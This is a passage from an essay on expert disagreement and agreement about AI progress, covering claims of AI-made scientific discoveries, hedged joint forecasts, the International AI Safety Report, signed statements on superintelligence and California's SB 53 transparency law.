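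### Whether AI can discover new science

All the authors expected that AI systems in early 2029 would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Companies have since announced several results that might count against this, but outsiders have not verified the most important ones.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something useful, but it did not make the discovery independently.

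OpenAI made a larger claim on October 6, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. One contains a proposed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine any of them. Even when a proof passes the computer's check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean and that the result is new.

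Kirgis and colleagues reported clearer limits in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results.

The essay defines "independently" and "science" less carefully than it defines strong AGI. Readers may disagree about whether a discovery is independent when a person chooses the problem and a model solves it alone, and about whether mathematics counts as science. The prediction has not clearly failed, but if most of OpenAI's results hold up, defending it will require a narrow reading of those words.

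Readers might have trusted this prediction more because people with such different views all made it. That would be reasonable if the two groups were unlikely to make the same mistake, but forecasters with very different views have all underestimated AI progress before. If the prediction failed, it would also count less against the *AI 2027* group, who only barely agreed to the passage containing it and so presumably gave the opposite outcome a fairly high probability.

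### Whether the agreement was too cheap

One objection to phrases such as "we believe it is possible" is that they show very little agreement between the authors. Suppose one author thinks there is a 10% chance that every listed benchmark will saturate by 2028, and another thinks there is a 90% chance. Both can sign a sentence saying that it is possible, and nothing that happens in 2028 will prove the sentence false.

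The third point says firmly that most benchmarks will saturate in "the next few years", but it names 2027 or 2028 only when it describes what is possible. The example of an everyday failure is similar. None of the writers would be very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, but that statement is also consistent with AI succeeding.

Other sentences rule out more. When the authors say that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029, each of them must think the chance that it will is below 50%. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so he couldn't have signed the same sentence about 2032. The essay also gives the median date for each member of his team, so readers can see how close each one is to 2029.

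The hedged sentences are weak forecasts, but they help correct misreadings of both sides. The essay shows that Narayanan and Kapoor can imagine AI outscoring experts on every listed test within three years, though many people assume they deny that AI's abilities will keep improving. It also shows that the *AI 2027* team can imagine AI getting lost on an airline's website in 2029, though many people assume the team believes in smooth, unstoppable success. The workshop is also evidence of real overlap, because the participants looked for disagreement and failed to find it.

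The joint statement would have been more informative if each author had given a probability for every prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimating the chance of a catastrophe, for which there is no track record, but benchmarks have clear outcomes and a long record of past scores.

When both groups make the same prediction, such as that benchmarks will saturate, its coming true can't show which side is right. A commenter under the Asterisk essay asked which observable events in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay doesn't answer this, though it reports ongoing joint work on measurements that would distinguish the two futures it describes. The agreement can still keep either side from claiming that a shared prediction proves the other wrong. When GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, neither group could fairly say that the other had thought it impossible.

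### Reports that record disagreement

Larger groups need another method, because a hundred people can't edit every sentence until all of them are satisfied. The *International AI Safety Report* began after governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Kapoor and Charlotte Stix were among the writers, Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the senior advisers, and Eli Lifland and Matthijs Maas were among the informal reviewers. The report therefore involved people from both sides of the Common Ground essay, as well as Stix and Maas, who had proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI.

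None of them had to agree with the result. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups, or even of the chair, who has ultimate responsibility for it. This lets Bengio and colleagues describe a dispute without settling it. They write that by 2030 progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and they illustrate the range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. On jobs, they report that some economists expect new work to make up for what AI replaces, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly.

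Readers learn from this which positions are respectable, but not why Kapoor and Hinton, for example, might favor different ones. The report also makes no policy recommendations, although agreement came most easily on policy in the Common Ground essay. Governments nominated many of the experts, and recommendations to those governments would probably have made the report harder to approve.

When a report openly records disagreement, the disagreement can become the main story. The UK government promoted the 2024 interim report partly for highlighting areas of uncertainty, consensus or dissent, but Computer Weekly's headline mentioned only the dissent: "Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety".

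The 2026 edition is also relevant to the dispute about distraction. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the new one to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel was going to cover the broader questions. A critic could say that attention to advanced AI has pushed present harms off an official agenda. A defender could answer that the UN panel will cover those harms separately, and that the report still includes some present harms, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. The experiments on news headlines can't show which of them is right.

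The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes a disclaimer that describes the text as a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel's members lend more support to their text than the contributors to Bengio's report lend to theirs, but the disclaimer doesn't show which members doubt which points.

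| Text | What a person's name on it means | Where disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|
| Common Ground essay | The author accepts the text, apart from stated exceptions | In the text and footnotes, with names |
| International AI Safety Report | The person wrote, advised or commented | In the text, mostly without names |
| UN panel's preliminary report | The member broadly agrees | The disclaimer allows for it without naming anyone |
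| Statement with many signatures | The signer supports a single sentence | Nowhere |

### Statements with many signatures

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They agreed on a principle without specifying a policy. A researcher who wants to stop the development of advanced AI and a chief executive who is developing it can therefore both sign, and each can then say that the statement supports what they were already doing.

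The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 takes the opposite approach, making a specific demand without giving reasons. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes the text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 1,300 people had signed by the time the article was published. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, as the organizer.

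The press was struck by the range of signatories, from the Duke and Duchess of Sussex to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Despite their political differences, they may not disagree much about AI, because anyone who signs has to believe that superintelligence is at least possible and that building it now would be too dangerous. Those are two of the main premises of the superintelligence view. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they would have trouble saying what the ban covers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could sign but would have little reason to.

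The signers could still have had different reasons. One might fear extinction, another the power of a few companies, and another the loss of work that gives people dignity. A list of names doesn't show which of these mattered to whom, so although it is good evidence that a demand has support across political parties, it is weak evidence that people with different views of AI have found something to agree on.

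The people who agreed on the ban in 2025 could also fall back into disagreement over whether the conditions for lifting it have been met. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether researchers at AI companies count.

### From agreement to law

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that shared policies matter more than shared beliefs. They add that even the relatively easy policies that different sides agree on will be very hard to put into practice.

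An earlier agreement on transparency shows that such a policy can become law, at least in part. In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball published a proposal in TIME. That year Ball had argued against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe, while Kokotajlo had criticized OpenAI for opposing it. The governor vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency and contains parts of what Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for.

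| What Kokotajlo and Ball proposed | What SB 53 requires of the largest developers |
|---|---|
| Tell the public about major new capabilities while a model is still in development | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models in internal use, which the public does not see |
| Publish the goals and rules that a company trains its models to follow | Nothing comparable |
| Publish the reasons for thinking a model is safe | Publish a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments when releasing a new model |
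| Protect whistleblowers | Protect employees whose work concerns these risks |

There is no sign that the proposal caused the law. After his veto, the governor asked a group of academics for advice, and they also recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. But legislators could pass SB 53 without deciding how dangerous AI is. People who expect superintelligence soon can use the published frameworks to look for warning signs, while others can use them to check whether companies keep their promises.

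New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither SB 53 nor the Common Ground essay settles who should verify what the companies publish. The Common Ground essay calls for independent audits, but SB 53 does not require them.
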